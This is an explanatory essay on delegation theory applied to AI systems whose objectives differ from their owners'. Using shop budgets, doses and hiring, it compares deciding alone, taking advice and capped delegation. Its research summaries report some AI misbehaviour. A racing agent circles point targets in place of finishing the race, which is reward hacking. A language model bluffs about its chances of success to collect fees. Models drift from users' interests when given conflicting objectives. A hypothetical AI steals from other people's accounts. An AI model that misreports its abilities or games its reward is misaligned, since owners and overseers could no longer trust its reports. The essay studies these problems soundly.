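# When to hand decisions to an AI system whose objectives differ from ours

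## What is at stake in giving an AI system the right to decide?

Delegation theory is the part of economics that studies whether someone in charge should make a decision or leave it to someone who knows more but might choose slightly differently. It goes back to work that Bengt Holmström published in 1977 and 1984. Economists have since applied it to owners and their division managers, to legislatures and the agencies they oversee, and to judges and juries. Organisations face the same choice whenever they let an AI system set a price, screen a job application or adjust a dose, because the system may have far more information than they do and may also have slightly different objectives.

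Suppose a woman owns a chain of shoe shops and has an AI system that can set the chain's weekly advertising budget, anywhere from nothing to €100,000. She is the principal, the party whose interests the decision should serve and who chooses who decides. The AI system is the agent, the party that may get the decision. The right budget changes from week to week with the weather, the stock in the warehouse and competitors' prices. The system has private information because it reads all of these, while she has time for almost none of them. But the vendor trained the system to raise sales, and she cares about profit. Every week the system would spend, say, €10,000 more than she would if she had read the same data. This gap is the bias, the difference between the actions the agent and the principal would choose if both knew the facts, so giving either of them more data would not close it.

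If she sets the budget herself, she will often get it wrong, sometimes badly. If the system sets it, the figure will closely reflect the facts but be €10,000 too high. Delegation theory is a way to compare these two losses.

*Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) gives three reasons for treating a language model as an agent with its own preferences. The model may have information its user lacks, it has a range of outputs to choose from, and after training it behaves as though it maximised implicit preferences that the user does not directly control. In these economic models, "wanting" refers only to this behaviour. One of the paper's examples is a chatbot that its developers optimise for how helpful an answer seems during the conversation. The paper shows that a rational user may get no benefit from such a system even when all its statements are accurate.

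Even careful engineering can leave an AI system with this kind of bias. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the reward function that developers write for an AI with an employment contract, since neither can cover every circumstance. The paper concludes that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable. For example, when OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, the system learned to circle around the targets that gave points and never finished the race. The owner of a biased system cannot solve the problem just by restricting what it can do. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) points out that an agent needs freedom of action to use its better knowledge, and that the same freedom lets it do damage when its goals differ from the owner's.

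### The assistance game, where both sides share one payoff

Some AI alignment research starts from a different model, the assistance game. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a game between a human and a robot who both receive the human's reward. At the start, only the human knows what that reward is. The robot begins with a set of possible rewards and learns from what the human does. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still uses this division of knowledge.

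In their example, a human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and a robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Suppose the human values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Left to herself, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, since one of each is worth only 1. But if the robot started out treating every paperclip value between 0 and 1 as equally likely, seeing two paperclips will lead it to estimate that she values them at about 0.75. It will then make 90 paperclips, which are worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot infers that she is close to indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.04 on her own items and gains 3.2 on the robot's. She therefore benefits from teaching the robot her preferences, and she has no reason to withhold any of them, because the robot gains nothing by misusing what it learns.

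The shoe-shop owner's problem differs from the assistance game in two ways. In the assistance game, the human knows her own objective and the robot does not, while in the delegation problem the AI knows something about the world that the human does not. More importantly, missing knowledge is the only obstacle in the assistance game. Once the robot knows the human's objective, she could hand over every decision it is competent to make and lose nothing. The owner's budget system could know her preferences exactly and still overspend, because it maximises something else.

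Researchers disagree about which picture fits real AI systems, and one of the people who proposed the assistance game has argued for both. In 2016 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues held that human employees bring their own desires to work, whereas misalignment in AI comes entirely from a lack of information, because designers who could characterise the right reward could program it in. Two years later Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield accepted that designer and machine share a goal in principle, but argued that their interests conflict once developers have begun training the system on a reward that differs from what people value, because the human and the system then each act to do well by their own measure. The assistance game therefore suits a machine that stays uncertain about its objective and treats human behaviour as evidence about it, while delegation theory suits a machine whose objective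 is already fixed and slightly wrong. Delegation theory fits the budget system better, because nobody designed that system to be uncertain about whether sales were the right objective.

### Control without payments

An employer would normally use financial incentives to manage a biased employee. In the simplest textbook case, the employer sells the whole project to the employee for a lump sum. The employee then keeps all the returns, so he has an incentive to choose the most productive action, provided he can afford the price and does not mind the risk.

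Delegation theorists such as Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, study a principal who cannot commit to payments that depend on what happens. She can only choose a set of permitted decisions, from which the agent picks the one he likes best. Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, illustrate this with a judge and a jury. The jury knows more about the evidence and may prefer reaching a verdict to reaching none. The judge does not pay jurors for good verdicts, but she can instruct them on which verdicts they may return.

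The assumption that the agent cannot be paid is a simplification for human organisations, since firms do pay bonuses, but it is almost literally true for an AI system. The budget system draws no salary and cannot buy the advertising department. The rewards that developers use in training look like payments, but they work by changing what the system aims at, so in the terms of this theory they alter its bias before the decision arises. Korinek and Balwit draw a similar distinction between economists, who usually take the agent's goals as given and ask how to motivate him, and alignment researchers, who ask how to give an agent the right goals. They also think the two problems are more alike than they look, since parents and managers try to instil goals too. An owner who has bought a finished system and cannot retrain it controls only who decides and which actions she allows.

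The principal must also be able to keep a promise not to overrule the agent, which is a demanding requirement. Alonso and Matouschek (2004), in *Relational Delegation*, repeat an older observation that decision rights inside a firm are always "loaned, not owned", because the boss can overrule her subordinate afterwards. An employee who expects to be overruled may slant what he reports. The baseline model assumes that the principal cannot take back a decision once she has delegated it.

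### The baseline model

Put the advertising budget on a scale where 0 means nothing and 1 means €100,000. Write θ for the state, which here is simply the right budget for the week. The system observes θ. The owner does not, and she regards every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Whoever decides chooses an action y, which can be any number. The two parties then suffer these losses:

- the principal loses (y − θ)²
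- the agent loses (y − θ − b)²

The owner's ideal budget is therefore θ, and the system's is θ + b. With an overspend of €10,000, b is 0.1. Anesi and Seidmann take this model from Holmström as their benchmark. It is also the standard example in the study of cheap talk, which is advice that is free to give and binds nobody.

Suppose first that the owner decides alone. She cannot respond to θ, so she has to pick one number y for every week. Averaging (y − θ)² over all values of θ from 0 to 1 gives

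(y − ½)² + 1/12.

Her best choice is y = ½, a flat €50,000, which removes the first term and leaves an expected loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. She cannot reduce it further, because 1/12 is the variance of a number equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

Now suppose that she hands the decision over completely. The system chooses θ + b, which misses her ideal by exactly b whatever the state, and she loses b² every week. Full delegation is better when b² is less than 1/12, which means

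b < 1/√12 ≈ 0.289.

She should let the system decide rather than return to a flat €50,000 as long as it overspends by no more than €28,900 a week. With the actual bias of 0.1, her loss is 0.01, less than an eighth of her loss from deciding alone.

That limit looks generous, largely because the owner in this model knows nothing about the week in question and would do poorly deciding alone. If she knew that the right budget lay within a particular band of €20,000, the variance of what she did not know would be 0.2²/12, or 0.0033, and the limit on b would drop to about 0.058. Delegating to a system that overspends by €10,000 would then be worse than deciding alone. In general, full delegation beats deciding alone when the bias is smaller than the standard deviation of what the principal does not know. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found a similar rule for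 a harder comparison, in which the principal could also ask the agent for advice. She should still delegate so long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty.

The exact figure of 0.289 also depends on squaring the losses. With a flat budget of €50,000, the owner misses the right budget by €25,000 on average, while a system with b = 0.28 would miss it by €28,000. The system is still the better choice in the model, because her misses can reach €50,000 and squaring gives large misses extra weight. If her loss were simply the size of the miss, the limit would be 0.25.

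*Random Cap* (2026), a recent paper on limits for biased agents, distinguishes the roles of its two main assumptions. Squared loss mostly keeps the mathematics manageable, since only the mean and variance of the action then matter. Constant bias is the more restrictive assumption in economic terms. Suppose the system's overspend grew with the size of the budget, from nothing in the quietest week to €40,000 in the busiest, giving an average bias of 0.2. In both this paper and *Delegation without Priors* (2026), the owner bears the squared bias in each state separately, so the expected loss would be the average of those squares, 0.053, rather than the square of the average bias, 0.04. For a given average bias, variation always increases the expected loss.

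Some evidence already suggests that real systems vary in this way. *Welfare-Opaque Income* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) had five AI models choose among scored combinations of working hours and income for a user, in 4,500 runs. When told to serve the user faithfully, the models picked the highest-scoring option every time. When given a conflicting objective, Anthropic's Claude mostly stayed with the user's best option, Zhipu's GLM tended to go below it, OpenAI's GPT-mini tended to go above it, and Alibaba's Qwen moved substantially in both directions. A single number for the bias is a rough approximation for a system like Qwen, because an agent that overshoots by 0.2 half the time and undershoots by 0.2 the other half has an average bias of zero but still causes the principal a loss of 0.04.

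### When both deciders make mistakes

In practice, an owner knows something about her own shops, and an AI system misreads some of its data. The model extends easily to this case. The human now chooses θ plus an error with mean zero and standard deviation s_H, and the AI chooses θ + b plus an error with mean zero and standard deviation s_A. The errors are independent of each other and of the state.

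If the human decides, her expected loss is the variance of her error, s_H². If the AI decides, it misses by b plus its error. The square of that sum has three parts: b², the squared error, and twice the product of the two. The product averages zero, since the error is as likely to offset the bias as to add to it. What remains is b² + s_A². She should therefore delegate when

b² + s_A² < s_H².

Handing the decision to the AI is better when the sum of its bias and error is less than the human's error. The baseline model is the special case in which the AI makes no errors and the human's error variance is 1/12.

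If the human's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the AI's 0.1, the largest acceptable b² is 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03, so b can be at most about 0.173, or €17,300 a week. In the table, the human's standard deviation stays at 0.2 and the AI's varies.

| Standard deviation of the AI's error | Largest bias worth accepting |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0.132 |
| 0.10 | 0.173 |
| 0.05 | 0.194 |
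| 0 | 0.200 |

An AI that is only as accurate as the human must be free of bias to decide as well as she does. Halving its error from 0.2 to 0.1 makes room for a bias of up to 0.173, and eliminating the remaining error adds only 0.027. The limit never rises above the human's own error, so on any one kind of decision, growing capability cannot justify an ever larger bias. The limit also falls as the human improves. If she cut her own error to 0.1, an AI with an error of 0.1 would have to be free of bias just to match her.

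The rule covers one kind of decision at a time, so a good record with advertising budgets doesn't justify letting the same system hire staff. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) finds that handing over particular types of problem can be rational even when the AI's values are moderately off, if the gains in accuracy or reach are big enough, but that being willing to hand over any problem at all requires near-perfect alignment.

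The comparison does not depend on whether the owner's errors are independent of the system's, because only one of them decides. Independence would matter if the owner combined the two estimates, but then she would be taking the system's advice and keeping the decision.

A hospital that wants an AI to set doses has a better reason to be wary of the rule. One unbiased system might miss the right dose by 0.1 every time, sometimes high and sometimes low. Another might be exactly right 99 times in 100 and miss by the full width of the scale on the hundredth. Both have an error variance of 0.01, so the rule ranks them equally. That may be tolerable for an advertising budget, but with a drug the hundredth dose could kill someone. When losses aren't quadratic, the whole distribution of actions may matter, as *Random Cap* notes, and the standard deviation is then not enough to base the decision on.

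### Formal authority, real authority and discretion

Both extremes give one party full control over the decision. In practice the parties usually share control, and three terms help to describe how. Formal authority is the recognised right to make or overturn a decision. Real authority is effective control over the outcome, and it tends to go to whoever has the information. Discretion is the range of actions an agent may choose from without asking permission.

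The distinction between the two kinds of authority comes from Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). They observed that shareholders have limited control over their boards, top executives may dominate the boards, and those executives often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose. A principal with the right to overrule her subordinate will not use it if the subordinate is much better informed and their aims are not too far apart. The paper's model also includes the effort each side puts into gathering information, which the baseline model omits.

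Formally, the system's discretion is its delegation set, the list or interval of actions that the principal permits. An owner who decides alone in effect offers the system a set with one member, ½. Under full delegation, the set contains every number. She could also allow any amount up to a limit, such as €60,000. Whether such a limit works better than either extreme depends on the size of the bias.

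*Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a study of AI decision support in organisations, points out that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even when managers keep the formal sign-off. Suppose the shoe-shop owner insists on approving each week's budget but has no time to check the figures, so she signs whatever the system proposes. She keeps formal authority, and on paper the system has no discretion, but her expected loss is b² + s_A², the same as if she had handed over the decision.

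## When is it better to let the AI decide than to ask its advice?

Besides keeping to a flat budget or letting the AI system set the figure, the shoe-shop owner could ask the system what the right budget is and then decide for herself. In the baseline model, delegating works better than asking whenever the system's advice carries any information. This holds even though asking sounds safer, since she would expect to get the system's information and correct for its bias.

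### Why a biased adviser ends up being vague

Suppose the right budget this week is €40,000, but the system's objective is best met if she spends €50,000. If she believed whatever figure it gave, it would report €50,000. Once she noticed the pattern, she would subtract €10,000 from every report. The system would then do better by reporting €60,000, she would learn to subtract €20,000, and so on. This process never settles at a point where the system reports exact figures and she can reliably infer the right budget from them.

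Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much information can still get through. They looked for equilibria, patterns of behaviour that neither side can improve on by changing only its own part. In every equilibrium, the adviser in effect reports only which of several ranges the true value lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021), in their *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected incorrect statements in the proof, but the theorem stands.

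With a bias of 0.1, the system can send two useful messages, "low" if the right budget is below €30,000 and "high" if it is above. The owner sets the budget at the middle of the range she is told, which is €15,000 after "low" and €65,000 after "high". If the right budget is exactly €30,000, the system's preferred budget is €40,000, which is €25,000 away from both, so it has no preference between the messages. If the right budget is lower, the system prefers €15,000, and if it is higher, €65,000. The system therefore has no reason to send the wrong message, and the owner has no reason to ignore the message she receives.

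The "high" range is much wider than the "low" one because the system is always tempted to say "high", and a vague message is less tempting. The general rule follows from the same reasoning. Let t be the boundary between two neighbouring ranges, with width ℓ below it and ℓ′ above it. The owner sets either t − ℓ/2 or t + ℓ′/2. The system's ideal, t + b, must lie halfway between them, which gives ℓ′ = ℓ + 4b. Each range is therefore 4b wider than the one below. N ranges fit between 0 and 1 only if the lowest one still has some width, which requires

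2N(N − 1)b < 1.

When the bias b is 0.1, the left side is 0.4 for two messages and 1.2 for three, so two is the maximum. If b is 0.25 or more, even two messages are too many and the system's advice is useless.

### Comparing advice with delegation

Within a range of width L, the owner's expected loss is L²/12, by the same calculation that gave 1/12 for the whole scale. The right budget falls in that range with probability L. Adding up L³/12 over all N ranges gives her total expected loss:

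1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

The first term is what she would lose if the ranges were all equally wide. The second is the extra loss from making them unequal. With two messages and a bias of 0.1, the terms are 0.021 and 0.010, so she loses 0.031 if she asks for advice. That is much less than the 0.083 she loses with a flat budget, but she loses only 0.010 if she lets the system decide.

Delegation is also better than advice at every other bias for which advice is informative. The loss from delegation is b². In the formula for the loss from advice, the second term equals b² with two messages and is larger with more. The first term is always positive, so the total exceeds b².

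| Bias | Most messages possible | Loss with advice | Loss with delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.0132 | 0.0016 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 |
| 0.27 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0729 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 |

In the last two rows the system has only one message, which gives the owner no information, so she must choose between delegating and her flat budget. Asking for advice is never strictly the best choice.

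Delegation has its greatest relative advantage over advice when the bias is small. With the largest possible number of messages, the loss from advice is close to b/3, so dividing a small bias by ten divides the loss from advice by about ten and the loss from delegation by a hundred. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, explain Dessein's case for delegation in the same way: a biased agent distorts what he communicates by an order of magnitude more than he would distort the decision.

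If anything, the table overstates how well advice works. There is always another equilibrium in which the system says nothing meaningful and the owner ignores it, and the formula assumes they avoid it. That assumption is reasonable because, as lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare show, both sides prefer the more informative equilibrium when losses are squared.

### What the result depends on

This comparison assumes that the owner can commit to leaving the decision to the system, but not to how she will respond to its advice. If she could promise to set whatever figure the system reported, that would amount to delegating. If she delegated but kept correcting the budgets, the system's choices would again be only advice, or cheap talk. Dessein found that even keeping a veto typically leaves the principal worse off, unless the conflict of interest is extreme.

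The case for delegation also requires her to know the bias. Suppose instead that the system overspends by €25,000 in half the weeks and underspends by €25,000 in the other half, and only the system knows which kind of week it is. If she delegates, her loss is 0.0625 in either kind of week. If she asks whether the right budget is above or below €50,000, her best responses are €68,750 and €31,250, and her expected loss is about 0.048, so advice is better than delegation. The system says "above" too often when it leans towards overspending and too rarely when it leans towards underspending, so the distortions partly cancel out. A known upward bias of the same size would have made the advice worthless. The Qwen model described earlier, which erred substantially in both directions, may be closer to this case than to the baseline.

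Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof explain that if the size or direction of the conflict depends on something only the agent knows, communication may become more informative, and either delegating or asking for advice can be better. They add that advice can also be better if the agent has only part of the relevant information or if the principal has information of her own. A doctor who has examined the patient, for example, can combine what she saw with what the AI reports, but she can't do this if she delegates the decision.

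The baseline model also assumes that the system already knows the facts, whereas many AI systems choose what to look up. Deimen and Szalay (2017) study an expert who decides what to learn. If he makes the decision, he learns what he needs to find the action he prefers, and then takes it. If he only gives advice, the decision-maker discounts anything he learned for that purpose. In some problems this leads him to gather information that is equally useful to both of them, and asking his advice then works better than letting him decide.

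When there are only two possible actions, letting the AI decide and asking its advice can lead to the same decisions. For example, a manager who always follows the AI's recommendation on whether to interview a job applicant will interview exactly the people the AI would have chosen.

### Advice that the human can check

The models so far allow the system to misreport. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) contrasts such models with a line of theory, begun by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981, in which an adviser can withhold information but cannot lie. Ruling out lies reverses the result.

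Suppose the system can show the owner the sales and stock data behind its figure, and she can confirm that they are genuine, but it can also choose to show her nothing. If she set a budget of €50,000 whenever it showed nothing, the system would withhold the data only when the right budget was between €30,000 and €50,000, because only then would withholding them bring the budget closer to the one it wants. Knowing this, she should set a lower budget, say €40,000. But then the system would withhold the data only when the right budget was between €20,000 and €40,000, so she should go lower again. This repeats until she sets a budget of zero whenever the system shows nothing. The system then shows its data every week, and the owner sets the right budget and loses nothing.

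But checking takes time. If that time is equivalent to a loss of k each week, asking and checking is better than delegating only when k is less than b², which is 0.01 here. Checking is therefore not worthwhile for an owner whose system has a very small bias. The time needed also depends on the kind of advice. She can test a piece of code straight away, but she can't confirm a forecast of next week's demand until the week is over. A choice that makes sense for one user may also be bad for everyone together. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) argues that shared standards of knowledge can suffer when many people each find it convenient to delegate without safeguards.

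A developer might instead try to build a system that reports truthfully even though its goals are wrong. *Truthful AI* (2021) gives the example of an AI that maximises its owner's bank balance while remaining truthful. It might steal from other people's accounts if she let it act, but it would not lie to her. The owner of such a system should ask for its advice and make the decision herself, because she would lose nothing that way, while delegating would give her a loss of b². The system would also do better by its own measure. Its expected loss under cheap talk is 0.041 (the owner's 0.031 plus b²), but it would be only 0.01 if she could rely on it to tell the truth. Training that makes a system reliably honest would therefore be valuable even if it left the bias unchanged.

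Even partial honesty can make advice more useful. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof cite Kartik's result that when lying itself makes the adviser worse off, communication can improve and become more attractive relative to delegation. They also note that cheap talk in laboratory experiments is typically far more informative than the standard theory predicts, perhaps because some people dislike lying.

### How language models behave as biased advisers

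In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models the adviser's role in the baseline model. Each language model received the true state, its own bias and the payoff rule, then wrote a short message. The researchers collected 39,569 messages at biases from 0 to 0.12.

The models typically gave a precise figure, the true state plus their own bias, rather than a vague range. On a scale from 0 (no information) to 1 (full information), their messages averaged between 0.82 and 0.96 when they had a bias, while the best equilibrium scores between 0.18 and 0.53. These averages exclude Llama-3.3-70B, which too often failed to follow the required format. Telling the models to be honest rather than to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

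An owner who had seen enough of these messages could subtract the bias and recover something very close to the right budget. With an adviser like this, she should ask and then decide for herself. But the experiment is weak evidence that the models are honest, because vagueness would not have helped them. The receiver was a statistical procedure that the researchers fitted to each model's messages. It corrected for the exaggeration automatically, and a vaguer adviser would have ended up further from its own ideal. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown what the models would do in a setting that rewards vagueness.

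Some of the models could produce the vaguer messages when prompted. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, named a correct range in 84 to 99% of its messages after the researchers told it how many ranges the theory allows. An adviser that kept learning from the owner's corrections might also start to exaggerate by more than its bias, and she would then have to relearn what its figures meant.

### When the AI reports its own chances of success

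An AI agent gives a different kind of advice when a user asks whether it can do a job. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models a case in which the agent gains by exaggerating. A user faces a series of tasks. She can do each one herself, which always works but takes effort e, or pay a smaller fee c to an AI agent that may fail. A completed task is worth r to her. The agent knows whether its chance of success is high or low, but can report either. A strategic agent cares only about the fee, which it collects whenever she delegates, even if it fails.

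Let p be the chance of success, given what the agent has reported. Delegating gives the user rp − c, and doing the task herself gives r − e. She should delegate when

p > 1 − (e − c)/r.

If the task is worth €100, her effort costs €40 and the fee is €10, p has to be above 0.7.

Suppose that six tasks in ten are easy, and that the agent succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones. An honest agent would report high confidence only on the easy tasks. The user would delegate those and gain an average of €12 per task compared with doing everything herself. An agent that always claimed high confidence would succeed 66% of the time, and a user who believed it would delegate everything and be €4 per task worse off than with no agent. Delegation is therefore worthwhile only if she can tell which tasks to hand over.

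In practice she may not know whether her agent is honest. If strategic agents always claim high confidence, a high-confidence report still implies a success rate above 0.7 as long as fewer than three quarters of agents are strategic. If more than three quarters are strategic, she should stop delegating.

Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting cannot be an equilibrium in either period of a two-period version of the game. If the user expected every report to be honest, she would attribute any failure after a confident report to bad luck, since even easy tasks sometimes fail. A strategic agent could then claim high confidence on a hard task and collect the fee without hurting its reputation. Concern for its reputation reduces this bluffing but does not end it. The agent bluffs on only some of the hard tasks if one failure could lose it the user's trust and it cares enough about the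 next fee, but it bluffs on all of them if its reputation is strong enough to survive a failure.

The researchers then put a language model in the strategic agent's role. They told it its true chance of success on each task, so they could attribute any false report to the incentive rather than to poor self-knowledge. They varied the user's beliefs and the importance of the current fee across 100 situations. On average, the model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it was told it would probably fail. It did so on 98% of the tasks it was told it would probably complete, so it rarely understated its chances.

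The model bluffed less than the theory predicts. In situations where the equilibrium is to bluff on every hard task, it bluffed about 72% of the time. Its stated expectations help explain the gap. On average, it put the chance that the user would accept a confident report at 68%, when she was certain to accept.

In a second test, the model had to estimate its chances of answering multiple-choice mathematics questions correctly. It was already overconfident when the researchers asked outside the game, with an average confidence of 82% and an accuracy of 73%. Inside the game, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 10 to 19 percentage points. When the model was at least 90% confident, it was right 87% of the time outside the game but only 74% of the time inside it.

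In the €12 example, an agent that bluffed at the rate found in the first test would leave a trusting user with about €3. Arghal and colleagues calculate that, on average over the situations they studied, a user who believes the model's reports loses 68% of the gains that an honest agent would bring. They attribute 71% of this loss to information that the reports no longer contain, so even a user who knew exactly how often the model bluffed would lose nearly half of the potential gains. Scepticism can also have a drawback. In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) find in their model that more sophisticated people may interpret an AI's advice better but receive worse advice.

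The experiment used one language model, with calculations in place of human users. The model sought fees only because the researchers gave it a reason to, so the 56% figure does not measure how often commercial assistants bluff. However, Arghal and colleagues argue that such an incentive can arise without anyone designing it, because training on human feedback can produce manipulative and sycophantic behaviour.

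Exaggeration may have done so much more harm here than in *Truthful AI Advisors* partly because of the form of the report. If an adviser adds the same amount to every figure, a user can subtract it, but when the adviser can only say "high" or "low", exaggeration makes a hard task look the same as an easy one. This can't be the whole explanation, because the mathematics test allowed any level of confidence and the reports still became less informative.

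### An adviser that is truthful only some of the time

An owner may not know her adviser's objectives. In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) assume only that the adviser tells the truth with a known probability, α, and may say anything the rest of the time. The owner chooses the rule that gives her the best result if, in those other cases, the adviser says whatever would hurt her most. She is this cautious because she cannot rule out any particular output, and the paper doesn't claim that a misaligned AI is actively hostile.

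Even an adviser that is probably hostile may be worth following. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) describes a game with a prize behind one of N doors and an adviser that knows which one. Following the advice is better than guessing whenever the probability that the adviser is friendly is above 1/N. With ten doors and a 20% chance of friendliness, a player who follows the advice wins at least 20% of the time, while a player who guesses wins 10%. With two doors, the chance of friendliness has to be above one half. Dworczak and Smolin prove that for any question with N possible answers, the threshold is at least 1/N and at most one half, provided that better information would always improve the decision.

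Their main result is that the decision-maker should have a trust region, a set of reports she takes at face value. If a report falls outside it, she should act as if the adviser had reported the closest point on the region's edge.

They illustrate this with a doctor who is deciding whether to order more tests for a patient. She has formed her own view from an interview, and an AI has analysed an X-ray and reports the probability that the patient is ill. In the simplest version, illness and health are equally likely at the outset, both the doctor's and the AI's estimates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the two possible mistakes are equally bad. If α is above one half, the lower edge of the trust region is

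[√((1 − α)(1 + 2α)) − (1 − α)] / 2α

and the upper edge is 1 minus that number.

| Probability that the AI is truthful | Reports to take at face value |
|---|---|
| 0.50 or less | None |
| 0.60 | 45% to 55% |
| 0.75 | 36% to 64% |
| 0.90 | 24% to 76% |
| 0.99 | 8% to 92% |

Suppose the doctor thinks there is a 30% chance that the patient is ill, and the AI reports 95%. If she fully trusted the report, she would combine the two into a probability of 89% and order the tests. But if the AI is truthful with probability 0.75, she should treat its 95% as 64%. This lowers the combined probability to 43%, and she should not order the tests. The rule discounts near-certain reports because a truthful AI seldom has reason to send them, while a misaligned one could use them to mislead the doctor most.

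Crawford and Sobel's adviser, who has a constant bias, is vague about every value, whereas here only extreme reports lose any precision. The doctor also doesn't need to commit to her rule in advance, as the shop owner does when she delegates. At least when there are finitely many possible reports and possible observations by the doctor, Dworczak and Smolin show that the rule is also her best response to the most damaging adviser. She therefore has no reason to abandon it once she has heard the report.

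The approach needs a value for α, which Dworczak and Smolin take as given. It can also be too cautious, because the owner prepares for an AI that says whatever would do the most harm. An AI with a small, steady bias, like the budget system's, is far less dangerous. If an owner knows that her system always overspends by €10,000, preparing for the worst would waste that knowledge.

Sometimes the best rule has no middle ground. Suppose a firm must accept or reject applicants and knows nothing about them. Accepting all the suitable ones would bring in €30,000, and accepting all the unsuitable ones would cost €20,000. Without advice, the firm would accept everyone and gain €10,000. If it always followed an AI's recommendations, it would gain €30,000 from a truthful system, but it could lose €20,000 to a misaligned one that recommended only the unsuitable applicants. Following the AI is better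 when

30,000α − 20,000(1 − α) > 10,000,

which means that α must be above 0.6. Below that, the firm should ignore the AI completely. Above it, the firm should follow every recommendation, which amounts to letting the AI decide.

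## How much discretion should a biased AI get?

The shoe-shop owner can also let the system decide within limits by choosing its delegation set, the figures it is allowed to pick. She might set a spending limit, permit only a few round figures or forbid a range in the middle. *The Theory Of Optimal Delegation With An Application To Tariff Caps* (Amador and Bagwell, 2011) credits Holmström with the first analysis of this choice. The system picks the permitted figure closest to its own ideal, θ + b, so she wants the set that gives her the lowest expected loss.

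### The best cap in the baseline model

Without a limit, the system would always spend too much, so a minimum budget would either change nothing or push spending up further. The remaining option is a cap, c. The system then spends θ + b if that is below the cap, and c otherwise.

The cap binds whenever θ is above c − b. In those weeks the right budget is spread evenly between c − b and 1, so it averages (1 + c − b)/2. The best cap equals this average. If the average were higher than the cap, the owner would gain by raising the cap slightly, and if it were lower, she would gain by reducing it. Setting c = (1 + c − b)/2 gives

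c = 1 − b.

If the system's bias is €10,000, she should let it spend anything up to €90,000. The cap binds one week in five, when the right budget is above €80,000.

Her expected loss has two parts. When θ is below 1 − 2b, the system overspends by b and she loses b². When θ is above 1 − 2b, the budget sits in the middle of a range of width 2b, so she loses (2b)²/12, or b²/3, on average. Weighting the two by their probabilities gives

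(1 − 2b)b² + 2b(b²/3) = b² − 4b³/3.

| Bias | Best cap | Loss deciding alone | Loss with full delegation | Loss with capped delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.083 | 0.063 | 0.042 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |

At a bias of 0.4, full delegation is almost twice as bad as deciding alone, but capped delegation is still slightly better than deciding alone. The system spends the full €60,000 cap in four weeks out of five and spends less only when the right figure is below €20,000, so the arrangement is close to a flat budget. Capped delegation stays worthwhile until the bias reaches 0.5, where the cap falls to €50,000 and the system would spend exactly that every week. Without a cap, delegation stops being worthwhile at a bias of 0.289.

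The cap helps little when the bias is small. It removes a fraction 4b/3 of the loss from full delegation, where b is the bias, so it removes 13% of the loss when b is 0.1 and 53% when b is 0.4. Even with the cap, the system overspends by the full €10,000 in ordinary weeks.

A cap that is too tight can be worse than none. With a bias of 0.1, a cap of €80,000 gives the owner the same loss as full delegation, and anything lower gives her a larger one. She would therefore do better with no cap if she overestimated the bias by more than a factor of two. If she instead underestimated the bias, keeping the cap at €90,000 when the true bias was 0.4, her loss would be 0.102, more than if she had decided alone.

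Holmström proved that no other set of permitted budgets, however complicated, does better in this baseline case. Amador and Bagwell show that the best cap in much more general models must also be right on average across the cases where it binds.

### Spending limits, dose ranges and lists of permitted actions

The formula assumes that the right budget could be anything from nothing to €100,000. If the owner can narrow that range, she should set the limit at the top of the narrower range minus the bias. In a week when the right budget must be between €40,000 and €80,000, the limit should be €70,000. She should give the system some discretion only if its bias is less than half the width of the range. Otherwise, she should fix the budget at the middle of the range.

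Amador and Bagwell apply their model to world trade agreements, in which governments negotiate maximum tariffs rather than exact ones. Governments often set tariffs below the maximum because, in the model, the maximum is there for times when political pressure for protection is high. The owner should likewise expect her system to stay below its €90,000 limit in most weeks. If it reached the limit in 30% of weeks instead of 20%, that would suggest a bias of about €20,000, provided she is right about how budgets vary. She could learn this without finding out what the right budgets were.

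Suppose next that a hospital lets an AI set the dose of a drug. For a patient of a given weight, the right dose is equally likely to be anywhere from 200 to 400 mg, and the system tends to give 40 mg too much. The rule gives a maximum of 360 mg, but it assumes that an overdose is no worse than an underdose of the same size. If overdoses are k times as harmful, the same calculation shows that the best maximum is below the top of the range by √k times the bias. With k = 4, the maximum falls to 320 mg.

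A dose range also protects patients against the rare large errors described earlier. To guard against those errors, the range may need a minimum as well as a maximum.

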